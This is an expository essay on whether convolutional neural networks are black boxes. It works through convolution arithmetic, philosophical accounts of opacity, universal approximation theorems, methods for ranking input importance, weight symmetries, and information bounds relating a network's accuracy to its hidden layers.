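# Is a Convolutional Neural Network a Black Box? What Classification Accuracy Reveals About Internal Representations

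## Convolutional networks, their hidden representations, and the senses of "black box"

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model used mainly on images. It passes a picture's pixel values through a series of layers and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "truck". Engineers choose the layout of the layers, but nobody writes the rules that tell a cat from a truck. Training starts with random numbers, called weights, and adjusts them over many labelled examples until the scores are right often enough. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford computer vision lecture, dates the dominance of these networks to roughly 2012 to 2020. Since 2021 another design, the transformer, has taken over.

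People often call a CNN a black box. We can measure how accurately it labels pictures, but accuracy doesn't show how it produces the labels. Some conclude that we can learn nothing from the network's structure. Others have examined networks and catalogued what their parts respond to. To judge between these views, we need some idea of what the parts are and what "black box" means, since people use the phrase for at least three different complaints.

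### One image through a small network

A colour picture 32 pixels high and 32 wide enters the network as a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, because each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. In the example that Li and colleagues use, the first layer has six filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 5 × 5 × 3. The network places the filter over the top left corner of the picture, multiplies each of its 75 weights by the number underneath, and adds up the products plus one further number, called the bias, to get a single number. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. A window five pixels wide fits into 28 positions across a 32-pixel picture, so each filter produces a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, called its activation map.

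The textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images* shows what a filter can do with a much smaller example, a black-and-white picture six pixels high and eight wide, in which 1 stands for white and 0 for black. Each row has two white pixels, then four black, then two white. The filter has only two weights, 1 and −1, side by side, so it subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from that pixel. The table shows one row passing through this filter and the two operations that usually come next in a CNN.

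| Step | One row of numbers |
|---|---|
| Picture | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| After the filter [1, −1] | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0 |
| After ReLU | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After pooling in pairs | 1, 0, 0 |

In flat areas the terms cancel and the filter gives zero. It gives 1 where white turns to black and −1 where black turns to white. If the picture is turned on its side, so that its edges run horizontally, the output is zero everywhere. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, which anyone can confirm by doing the sums.

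ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero. Here it removes the black-to-white edge from the map, and catching that edge takes a second filter, [−1, 1]. Without some such bend between the layers, two convolutions in a row would amount to one larger convolution, and extra layers would add nothing. Pooling shrinks the map. The common version keeps only the largest number in each small block, which preserves the fact that there was an edge and blurs exactly where it was. (In the table the seventh number has no partner and drops out.)

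In the larger example, the second convolutional layer has ten filters and produces ten maps of 24 × 24. Each filter is 5 × 5 × 6, because a filter extends through all the maps of the layer before it. Suppose the network then pools these maps in 2 × 2 blocks, which leaves ten maps of 12 × 12, or 1,440 numbers. The final layer is linear. For each of ten labels, it multiplies the 1,440 numbers by 1,440 weights, then adds up the products and a bias to get a score. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. The whole network has 16,376 weights and biases, and processing one picture takes about 1.2 million multiplications. Published networks are far larger, but they consist largely of the same few operations.

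A convolutional network learns its filters through training. *Convolutions for Images* demonstrates this on the edge detector. The program starts from two random weights, compares the filter's output with the desired output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After ten rounds, one run arrived at 1.04 and −0.93. Only one filter reproduces the target exactly on that picture, so matching the outputs determines the weights. In a network with several layers, matching the outputs no longer does so. Reordering the six filters of the first layer, and the matching slices of the second layer's filters in the same way, changes the weights but leaves the network's scores the same for every possible picture.

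Li and colleagues report that in trained networks, first-layer filters often become detectors of oriented edges and opposing colours. Deeper layers tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters, and are harder to visualise. Part of the reason is that a number in the first layer of the example depends on a 5 × 5 patch of the picture, while a number in the second depends on a 9 × 9 patch that the first layer has already transformed.

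### Units, representations and directions

A *unit* is one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one filter and the activation map it produces. Many authors call this a "neuron" instead. The first layer of the example has six units and the second has ten.

The *representation* of a picture at some layer is the vector of all the activations that the layer produces for it. The first layer produces six numbers at each point of a 28 × 28 grid, so its representation has 4,704 numbers. Researchers call these representations hidden, or latent, because they are neither the input nor the output. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which examined CNNs unit by unit, writes the whole network as g(f(x)), where x is the picture, f is everything up to the chosen layer and g is everything after it. Any information about the picture that the network uses to pick a label must be present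 in f(x), because f(x) is the only input to g.

Writing down a vector requires a *basis*, a set of axes. The natural basis has one axis per unit. A *direction* is any weighted combination of units. Suppose that at one point of the grid the six activations are (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0). The direction (0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.8, 0) mixes the second and fifth units, and the activation along it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. There is no algebraic reason to prefer the natural basis, so whether single units mean more to people than arbitrary mixtures do is an empirical question. Bau and colleagues tested it by counting concept detectors, units whose strong activations overlap with image regions that people label with one concept, such as "lamp".

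*Accuracy* is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. One can compute it from the network's answers and the correct labels, without access to f(x). A single layer's *discriminative power* is how well it separates the classes. One can measure this by freezing the layer, training a simple classifier on its representation and computing that classifier's accuracy.

### Three complaints under one name

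*The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a KDnuggets article by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, gives the popular meaning of "black box": people can observe a system's inputs and outputs but cannot reason about what happens in between. There are several possible reasons for this.

The owner of a network may keep its weights secret. For example, a company may run the network on its own servers, so that customers send in pictures and get back labels. We call such a model *withheld*. The owner can fix this by releasing the weights.

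A model can also be a black box when its weights are visible but no one can interpret them. We could print all 16,376 numbers in the example network and still be unable to explain from them why it classified a picture as "truck". Such a model is *illegible*. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018), a survey of work on CNNs, uses "black box" in this sense. It attributes the problem to end-to-end learning, which trains all the layers together towards the final label, so that people have difficulty following the logic at any point before the output.

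The remaining complaint, a more philosophical one, is that the structure of the model may carry no information about the structure of the function it fits. In the equation for a pendulum, the symbol for length stands for the pendulum's length. A CNN, by contrast, is a general-purpose fitting device (a large enough network can approximate practically any function), and the same arrangement of layers can be used to classify trucks or tumours. On this view, the weights are just whatever numbers produced the fit. We can call such a model *uninformative*.

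Legibility and informativeness are separate properties of a model. A cubic curve fitted to a set of points is legible, because it has only four coefficients and a schoolchild can follow the calculation, but it is uninformative if its coefficients correspond to nothing in the process that produced the points. A CNN could be the reverse, with an orderly internal structure that nobody has yet worked out how to read.

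A published CNN is certainly not a black box in the sense of being withheld. Bau and colleagues recorded the activation map of every convolutional unit in networks from four design families, for every image in a large labelled collection. The dispute is about whether such networks are illegible, and if so for how long, and whether they are uninformative. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, addresses the related issue of how much understanding scientists can get from a model, and uses deep neural networks to argue that neither a model's complexity nor its being a black box limits that understanding.

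### Opacity according to Humphreys

Philosophers of science had a term for computations that people can't follow before they turned to neural networks. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know some epistemically relevant element of the process at t. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the epistemically relevant elements. He was writing about computer simulations, which perform too many steps for any person to examine. The small CNN comes close to this, since a person doing one multiplication per second would need about two weeks without sleep to follow a single picture through it.

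Under this definition, whether a process is opaque depends on the reader and the date, so an opaque process can in principle stop being opaque. The definition's weak point is the word "relevant". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that the word causes trouble whether the elements of a process are taken to be large or small. In the example, large elements would be two convolutions, a pooling step and a linear layer, which anybody can know. Small elements would be single multiplications, and it is doubtful that each of them matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, whose repair of the definition Beisbart discusses, call a computation opaque if nobody can survey all the steps that justify its result. This seems to miss the worry about CNNs, because people are puzzled about why the multiplications produce the label "truck", and hardly anyone doubts that the computer did them correctly.

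Beisbart's own proposal fits the case better: a method is opaque to the degree that humans have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise. On this view, research can reduce opacity without eliminating it.

Humphreys also borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, but the tape alone would not show anyone how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. Similarly, a complete record of a CNN's activations does not give a reader the higher-level terms needed to summarise it, and people still have to find out whether good ones exist for a given network. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the agent's limitations at all. If that is right, more skill and patience would not remove it.

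### Lipton on transparency and explanation after the fact

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates *transparency*, which concerns how a model works, from *post-hoc explanation*, which extracts further useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Researchers still use the paper as a framework.

He distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree means "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but no comparable guarantee existed for deep networks when he wrote.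 The small CNN is not simulatable, and there is no such proof for its training. Its edge filter has an intuitive explanation, as decomposability requires, but one would have to examine the units in deeper layers to find out whether they do too.

Later papers use Lipton's terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, nests the levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A published CNN seems to qualify under that definition, though it does not under Lipton's.

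Lipton's main target was the belief that linear models and decision trees are interpretable while neural networks are not. A linear model with a handful of inputs is easy to read. But one with a million inputs, as in KDnuggets' example, may depend on so many small weights that naming the few largest misdescribes it. Even a single weight can mislead. The association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Unwieldy rule lists and very deep trees can be less transparent than a compact network. These examples don't make CNNs transparent, but they do show that opacity depends a good deal on size, and that a claim about interpretability means little until its author defines the term.

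Post-hoc explanations include captions generated by a second model, comparisons with similar training examples, and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels whose alteration would most change a score. Lipton warns that such explanations can be plausible but wrong. A saliency map is valid only for the exact input, and changing one pixel may produce a very different map. He also classes the visualisation of hidden layers as post-hoc, though he grants that the division is not absolute. For example, researchers study units after training, which makes the work post-hoc, but they seek decomposability, an account of what each part does.

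Lipton also observed that the standard scores need only predictions and correct labels, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something the scores leave out. That might be information about which features the network uses. Zhang and Zhu's survey describes a CNN that judged whether a face was wearing lipstick. Masking the mouth or pasting in a different one did not significantly change the network's lipstick score, because it was relying on other parts of the face. The network's accuracy will still be high if lipstick nearly always accompanies those other features in the test photographs.

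We then need to ask both what people can infer about the inside of a network from its accurate classifications and what they can learn by examining its units and weights. Someone can think that accuracy reveals very little about the inside and still expect to learn a great deal by examining it.

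## The argument that a network can fit a function without disclosing its structure

In *Global Sensitivity Estimates for Neural Network Classifiers*, Fernández Navarro, Carbonero Ruz and colleagues (2017) write a much-repeated complaint that people have traditionally seen neural networks as black boxes because the networks approximate hidden relations well, yet "their structure seldom provides any insights on the structure of the functions being approximated". Readers often draw a stronger conclusion, that because a network can fit anything, its structure can't tell us much about the particular function it has fitted.

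Fernández Navarro and colleagues describe this view and challenge it with a method that splits the variance of a trained network's output into shares, one for each input and one for each combination of inputs. If the output were 2A + B, and the two inputs varied independently with equal variance, A would account for 80% of the output's variance and B for 20%. One can calculate the shares exactly with integrals for networks built from product units, which multiply their inputs together, but has to estimate them by sampling for the more common sigmoid units. So even with this method, how much one can derive directly from a network's form depends on the kind of unit.

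In the 1990s the complaint was mostly about input variables. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a page on regression techniques from about 1995, warns of the "black box nature" of these networks, in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. It describes the problem as worst when there are many inputs, and recommends fitting a regression tree first to cut their number. Nord and Jacobsson (1998), in *A novel method for examination of the variable contribution*, likewise trace the label to the lack of a simple way to interpret what each variable contributes. (They abbreviate "computational neural networks" to CNN, which has nothing to do with convolution.)

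By 2018 the complaint had shifted to the hidden layers of convolutional networks. Zhang and Zhu write in their survey that deep networks obtain "high discrimination power at the cost of low interpretability", which implies that a more interpretable network would have to be less accurate. The survey doesn't measure this tradeoff, and some of the work it covers suggests otherwise. One object detector uses a grammar to break each object into parts without part labels, and Zhang and Zhu report that it keeps the discriminative power of the ordinary version. Another method adds a term to the training objective that rewards each filter in a high layer for responding to one part of one category, such as an animal's head. Accurate networks were hard to interpret in 2018, but that doesn't show that their accuracy depended on being hard to interpret.

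### The universal approximation theorem

The mathematical support for the complaint dates from 1989. George Cybenko, in *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function*, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, in *Multilayer feedforward networks are universal approximators*, proved closely related results about networks with a single hidden layer. Such a network computes

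g(x) = c₁σ(a₁·x − b₁) + … + c_N σ(a_N·x − b_N)

Here x is the list of inputs and N is the number of hidden units. Each unit has its own list of weights a, a threshold b and an output weight c. The function σ is the same for every unit, and in the original results it is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, the theorem guarantees that, for some N, there are weights and thresholds for which |g(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x in the region.

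Zhou (2018), in *Universality of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that later authors extended the theorem to a much wider range of functions σ. Under mild conditions, it holds if and only if σ is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding them together doesn't raise their degree. For example, any sum of cubics has degree at most three. ReLU qualifies because it has a bend, which no polynomial has.

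*A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, shows why the theorem is true. In its simplest case, the network has a single input x between 0 and 1. A sigmoid unit with an input weight of 1,000 rises from almost 0 to almost 1 so abruptly that we can treat it as a step. The bias sets the step's position, so a bias of −200 puts it at x = 0.2. If a second unit has its step at 0.4, and the two units have output weights h and −h, their weighted outputs add up to h between 0.2 and 0.4 and to zero elsewhere, forming a bump. Ten hidden units make five such bumps, enough to cover the whole interval.

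Suppose that f(x) = x². We can set the heights of the five bumps to the values of x² at the middle of each stretch, which are 0.01, 0.09, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81. The worst error is 0.19, just below x = 1, where the network gives 0.81 and the right answer is nearly 1. With 100 bumps the worst error falls to about 0.01. (Real sigmoids are not quite vertical, which leaves a narrow faulty strip at each step. The chapter deals with this by adding up many scaled-down sets of bumps, each shifted slightly, so that any given x falls in the faulty strip of at most one set.)

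With two inputs, we make one bump along each axis and add them. The sum is 2h where the bumps cross and h along the arms of the cross. A unit in a second hidden layer with a threshold of 3h/2 removes the arms and leaves a tower. Towers of different heights, placed side by side, can approximate any continuous function of two inputs, and the same construction works for more inputs.

A real image classifier cannot work this way, because the construction would need far too many towers. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Even if we divided each input into only two ranges, dark and bright, we would need 2³⁰⁷² towers, a number with 925 digits. The small CNN in the previous section has only 16,376 weights and biases.

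### The versions for convolutional networks

The 1989 theorems allow each unit to have any weights. A convolutional layer must reuse a few weights at every position, so it needed a separate proof. Zhou gave one for a simplified CNN that takes a list of d numbers and has one short filter per layer and no pooling. As the number of layers grows, the lowest achievable error for any continuous function goes to zero.

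Zhou's proof starts from an ordinary one-layer network and lays its lists of weights end to end to form one very long filter. He then splits the long filter into short ones. The filter (2, 3, 1), for example, has the same effect as (1, 1) followed by (2, 1), because 2 + 3z + z² = (1 + z)(2 + z). Every polynomial with real coefficients splits into factors of degree one or two, so every long filter can be split this way. Zhou chooses biases that keep the numbers positive in every layer before the last, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Those layers therefore act linearly, and only the last is nonlinear. The filters in the middle are factors of a polynomial and would work equally well in another order, so one wouldn't expect any of them to detect a feature such as an eye.

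*Approximation Properties of Deep ReLU CNNs* (2021) extends universality to two-dimensional images and standard multi-channel convolutions. It uses a similar strategy, in which a filter as large as the image reproduces a network with one hidden layer, and a stack of 3 × 3 filters then replaces the large filter. For a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels, the stack has 961 channels by its fifteenth layer.

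Zhou also bounds the error for a network with J layers and d inputs. The error shrinks at least as fast as √(log J) / J^(1/2 + 1/d), up to a constant that depends on the function, and the number of weights grows only in proportion to d. The bound holds only if the target function has more than 2 + d/2 orders of well-behaved derivatives, which means at least 1,539 for 3,072 inputs. It isn't obvious why the rule that separates trucks from cats should be that smooth, so the bound may not explain why CNNs cope so well with large inputs.

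All of these theorems state that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them or describe the weights that training does find. To illustrate the first point, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* notes that knowing some network can translate Chinese into English gives us no technique for building or even recognising it. The second point matters more here. The proofs use weights chosen for convenience, and there is no reason to expect training to produce the same ones.

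### From a family of models to one trained network

The non-disclosure argument uses a theorem about all the networks one can make by varying the size and the weights to draw a conclusion about one network trained on one task. Because those networks include a good fit for every function, we can't tell from the layout alone which function a network computes. A truck classifier and a tumour classifier may have the same layout. But their weights differ, and the theorem gives no reason to think that this difference can't be interpreted.

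Polynomials, like neural networks, can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval as closely as we like, yet we can still learn from their coefficients. If we throw a ball upwards and fit its height in metres with 2 + 5t − 4.9t², the coefficients are the starting height, the starting speed, and minus half the acceleration due to gravity. Fourier series, which build functions out of waves, are universal in a similar sense, and the largest terms in the series for a tide record can reveal the influence of the Moon.

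We don't always learn something from a fit, as the cubic curve in the previous section showed. It depends on how well the building blocks match the process, which we have to check in each case. Likewise, enough NAND gates (a NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1) can form a circuit for any Boolean function, yet engineers read circuit diagrams every day.

Even the bump network is a poor example of a network that fits a function without disclosing it. Its output weights are the heights of the bumps, so anyone who knows the construction can read approximate values of f from them. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* compares the network to a lookup table. The table gives the function's values but not its formula, which a reader could find only by noticing that 0.01, 0.09, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81 are squares.

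A defender of the argument could give a better reply: a periodic function has only one Fourier series, while many different settings of a network's weights can compute the same function, so we should be warier of reading meaning into any one weight than into a Fourier coefficient. I think this is a serious worry, but universality doesn't establish this non-uniqueness, since Fourier series are universal too and are still unique.

 

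### Translating a network into rules

Some researchers answered the complaint by translating networks into a form that people already considered readable. *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?* (Benítez, Castro and Requena, 1997) proved that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and a linear output computes exactly the same function as a set of fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule has conditions, such as "the temperature is greater than roughly 20", that can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit becomes one rule, and its output weight becomes the rule's conclusion.

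The translation needs an unusual connective, neither "and" nor "or", to join the conditions. If two conditions are true to degrees p and q, their combination is true to degree pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)). Two conditions at 0.9 reinforce each other and give about 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 cancel out and give 0.5. The formula comes from the sigmoid. Applying a sigmoid to the sum of two inputs gives the same result as applying it to each input and combining the two outputs with this formula.

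An exact translation of a network into fuzzy rules is no shorter than the original. A network with three named inputs and four hidden units becomes four rules that a specialist could check against what she knows. A network with 3,072 inputs and a thousand hidden units becomes a thousand rules with up to 3,072 conditions each. Since the equivalence runs in both directions, one could just as well conclude that large fuzzy systems are black boxes. The proof is a good answer to the claim that the weights have no meaning that words could express, but it doesn't do much to make a large network readable.

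The blogger behind Bayesian Investor argued in 2017 that this remaining difficulty is mostly one of complexity, and that the term "black box" obscures this. One can generally write out a network's decision as a formula of weighted terms, which may continue for another 20 or 1,000 terms. People reject such formulas because they want other things from an explanation, for example that it fits in working memory or has no arbitrary-looking numbers. That seems right about the formula, but a reader gains very little from it if the only way to work out what would change the decision is to run the whole calculation again.

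### Reading the importance of inputs from the weights

Ecologists often had a more modest aim, to learn which of a handful of named inputs, such as measurements of a habitat, mattered. Olden and Jackson (2002) proposed multiplying the weight from an input to each hidden unit by the weight from that unit to the output, then adding up the products. To judge whether a total was larger than chance would produce, they compared it with totals from networks trained on shuffled outcomes. An older method, Garson's algorithm, uses the absolute values of the weights and scales the results so that they sum to one.

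The two methods can disagree completely, for example in a network with two inputs, two hidden units, no biases, and both output weights equal to 1.

| Input | Weight to unit 1 | Weight to unit 2 | Garson's algorithm | Connection weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −3 | 75% | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 |

If the hidden units are linear, the output is (3A + B) + (−3A + B) = 2B. Input A has no effect, and the connection weights are exactly right. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* states more generally that the contributions in a linear network can be read directly from the coefficients. If the hidden units are ReLUs and B is zero, however, the output is 3|A|. A then has a large effect, but the connection weights don't show it because A's two weights, 3 and −3, cancel.

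Comparing the methods requires data for which the true importance of each variable is known. An earlier comparison used real ecological data, for which it was unknown. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, generated artificial data with relationships they had defined, trained networks on it, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking. The average similarity was 0.92 for the connection weights method and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. Only the connection weights method consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, performed worst.

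This is direct evidence against the strong form of the non-disclosure argument, because the structure of these networks revealed something about the functions they had fitted, and the researchers could check it. The finding that the connection weights method works best has held up less well. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most of the earlier comparisons had methodological shortcomings, ran his own simulations, and found Garson's method preferable to the connection weights in every sample. The toy network suggests one way simulations could disagree, since the better method depends on whether an input's effects change sign. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors*, which uses the connection weights on biological data, acknowledges that no method of this kind is a gold standard.

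Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, object that the connection weights depend heavily on the network's size and its random starting weights. They prefer to compute the slope of the output with respect to each input at every data point. In one test, they trained a network with ten hidden units on data in which the outcome was X1² − 0.5·X2 plus a little noise, and a third input, X3, had no effect. The average slope was −0.005 for X1, almost the same as the −0.003 for X3, because the positive and negative slopes of X1² cancel. Squaring the slopes, averaging them and taking the square root gave 1.94 for X1, 0.49 for X2 and 0.03 for X3, which ranks the inputs correctly.

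They also trained 50 networks at each of three sizes and found that, once a network had enough hidden units to predict well, the slopes hardly varied. They conclude that accurate networks will have the same slopes whatever their structure. Mathematics doesn't guarantee this, since the bump network can match x² as closely as we like while being flat almost everywhere. Their result applies to the smooth functions that training produced in their experiments. Any two networks that compute the same function also have the same slopes, so the slopes describe the function and not the structure, which was the subject of the original complaint.

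Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, didn't use the weights at all. They randomised one input after another and measured how much of the network's predictive ability depended on each. This is enough for many practical purposes. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks*, a hydrology study, used synthetic data to show that such checks are worth making, because the relationships extracted from a network were a better guide to whether it was correct than its average prediction error.

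### Why these methods don't carry over to pixels

An ecological variable such as water temperature means the same thing for every lake in the data, so it is useful to learn that temperature matters more than depth. A pixel has no such fixed meaning, because the one in row 10, column 14 may show fur in one picture and sky in the next. A ranking of pixels by their average importance would mostly reflect where photographers tend to put their subjects.

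Convolution makes the weights even less suited to this treatment. In the small CNN, the first layer's filters pass over a central pixel 25 times and a corner pixel once, so adding up the paths from each pixel partly measures its position. Doing this for the "truck" score, ignoring ReLU and pooling, would give one fixed number for each pixel and colour, which amounts to a single template of a truck. That template can't account for a network that recognises trucks on the left of some pictures and on the right of others.

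Splitting up the variance is also difficult. With 3,072 inputs, there are about 4.7 million pairs, and larger groups must be considered too because a wheel is identified by the joint pattern of many pixels. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar values, so it makes little sense to vary one while holding the others fixed.

For images, the useful variables would have to be things like edges, wheels and eyes, which are not among the inputs. If a CNN represents them, it does so in its hidden layers, where nobody has named them in advance. Zhang and Zhu note that a single filter in a high layer may respond to both an animal's head and its tail, so we can't assume that each filter will match one of these variables.

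## What a given accuracy implies mathematically about the layers inside

Three steps connect a network's hidden layers to its accuracy. First, the weights determine a function that gives each label a score for every possible picture. Second, the function determines the network's prediction for each picture in the test set, which is the label with the highest score. Third, comparing these predictions with the correct labels gives the accuracy. Each step discards information, so we can't simply work backwards from the accuracy to the layers.

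### From accuracy back to the function

Suppose that two networks each label 95% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, so that each makes 500 mistakes. They may get exactly the same pictures wrong. Or they may have no mistakes in common, in which case one network is right and the other wrong on 1,000 pictures. The number of ways to choose 500 pictures out of 10,000 has 861 digits, and the accuracy is the same for all of them. (A later section reports how much equally accurate networks differ in practice.)

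Even a full list of predictions doesn't determine the function. A prediction depends only on which score is highest, so doubling all the scores doesn't change it. The test set is also a tiny sample of the possible inputs. If each colour value has 256 levels, the number of possible 32 × 32 pictures has 7,399 digits. If we added one of the previous section's bumps to the function, narrow enough to miss every test picture, no prediction on the test set would change. Most of the untested pictures are meaningless noise, but they also include every photograph taken after the test.

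### Different units, same function

The remaining step leads from the function back to the weights. Consider two networks with a single input x and two hidden ReLU units each:

- Network A computes relu(x) + relu(−x).
- Network B computes 2relu(x) − relu(x + 1) + 1.

Between −1 and 1, both equal |x|, the size of x without its sign.

| x | A's units: relu(x), relu(−x) | B's units: relu(x), relu(x + 1) | A's output | B's output |
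|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |

Someone cataloguing A's units would call relu(−x) a detector of negative numbers. B has no such unit, because relu(x + 1) is active for both positive and negative inputs. No number of test inputs between −1 and 1 can distinguish the networks. They disagree at x = −2 because relu(x + 1) is zero there.

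The two formulas agree because relu(x) − relu(−x) = x. Substituting for relu(−x) turns A's formula into 2relu(x) − x. Network B uses −relu(x + 1) + 1 in place of −x, and the two are equal only when x ≥ −1. If we add a third unit, relu(−x − 1), to B's output, B equals |x| for every x. So testing on a wider range of inputs wouldn't always reveal which units a network has.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, uses the same identity to build a more striking pair. Both of his networks have two inputs and three hidden units, and they agree everywhere:

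relu(x + y − 2) + relu(−x − 1) + relu(−y − 1) − 6

relu(−x − y + 2) + relu(x + 1) + relu(y + 1) − 10

Each unit in one network is active exactly where its counterpart in the other is inactive. At x = y = 3, for example, both networks output −2, but the upper one has one active unit and the lower one has two. The outputs match only because the input weights of the three units sum to zero, and a small change to one weight would make them differ. Ramakrishnan proves that in networks with one hidden layer, an arbitrarily small change to the weights is enough to avoid such coincidences. After that change, the only other weights that compute the same function come from reordering or rescaling the units.

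*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) explains that both alternatives, reordering and rescaling, exist for every ReLU network. Reordering works as it did for the filters of the small CNN in the opening section. Rescaling works because relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c, so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's output. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) applies the same rules to convolutional layers by treating each channel's filter as one neuron. In the small CNN, we can arrange the six filters of one layer and the ten of the next in 6! × 10! ways, about 2.6 billion, without changing any score.

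Neither operation does much harm to interpretation. A reordered unit has the same activation map in a different place in the list, and a rescaled unit has the same map with larger or smaller numbers. But rescaling does make the size of a single weight meaningless, because a weight of 0.01 can do the same work as one of 100. (The connection weights method avoids this problem, because the rescaling cancels out in its products.)

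The function a network computes doesn't even determine its number of layers. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) gives the example of relu(1 − relu(1 − x)) and relu(x) − relu(x − 1). Both compute the same function, which rises from 0 to 1 as x does and is flat elsewhere. The first network has two hidden layers of one unit each, and the second has one hidden layer of two units.

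### The label information that every layer must carry

Accuracy places some limits on the layers. If a network labels 95% of pictures correctly, its layers can't have lost most of the information about the labels. Two results from information theory make this precise.

If ten classes are equally common, the label of a picture contains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Fano's inequality limits how uncertain we can remain about the correct label after seeing a prediction. If there are K classes and the prediction is wrong with probability e, the remaining uncertainty is at most

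h(e) + e log₂(K − 1), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The term h(e) is our uncertainty about whether the prediction is wrong. The other term covers our uncertainty about which of the remaining labels is correct if the prediction is wrong. With ten classes and 5% error, the sum is 0.286 + 0.158, or about 0.44 bits, so the prediction carries at least 2.88 of the label's 3.32 bits.

This result also applies to the hidden layers, because a calculation can't add information about the label that its input lacked (the data-processing inequality). The network computes its prediction from the last hidden layer, which it computes from the layer before, and so on back to the picture. Every layer through which all the information passes must therefore carry at least 2.88 bits about the label. The table gives the minimum for other accuracies.

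| Accuracy with ten classes | Label information in each such layer |
|---|---|
| 10% (guessing) | at least 0 bits |
| 50% | at least 0.74 bits |
| 80% | at least 1.97 bits |
| 95% | at least 2.88 bits |
| 99% | at least 3.21 bits |
| 100% | 3.32 bits |

In the small CNN, all the information passes through both convolutional layers. Many later designs have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it back further on. A convolution bypassed this way may carry less than the minimum, because the skip connection can carry the rest.

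The bound rules out some networks. For example, a layer with only four possible outputs carries at most 2 bits, so a network with 95% accuracy can't contain one. But satisfying the bound is weak evidence of what a layer has computed, because the raw pixels satisfy it too. By the data-processing inequality, they carry at least as much information about the label as any layer computed from them. A layer that only rearranged the pixels into a fixed new order would also satisfy the bound.

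The bound also applies to whole layers and implies nothing about any one unit. Suppose a picture shows a cat exactly when one of two units is active and the other isn't, and that all four combinations of active and inactive are equally common. Together the two units provide one bit of information about whether the picture shows a cat, which is enough to settle it, but either unit alone provides none.

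### What a linear last layer requires

The layer just before the output has to meet a stricter condition. The small CNN's final layer can only compute weighted sums of the 1,440 numbers it receives, so if the network is 95% accurate, those numbers must make the classes linearly separable for 95% of the pictures. We don't need to train a linear probe to confirm this, because the final layer is already a linear classifier that separates them.

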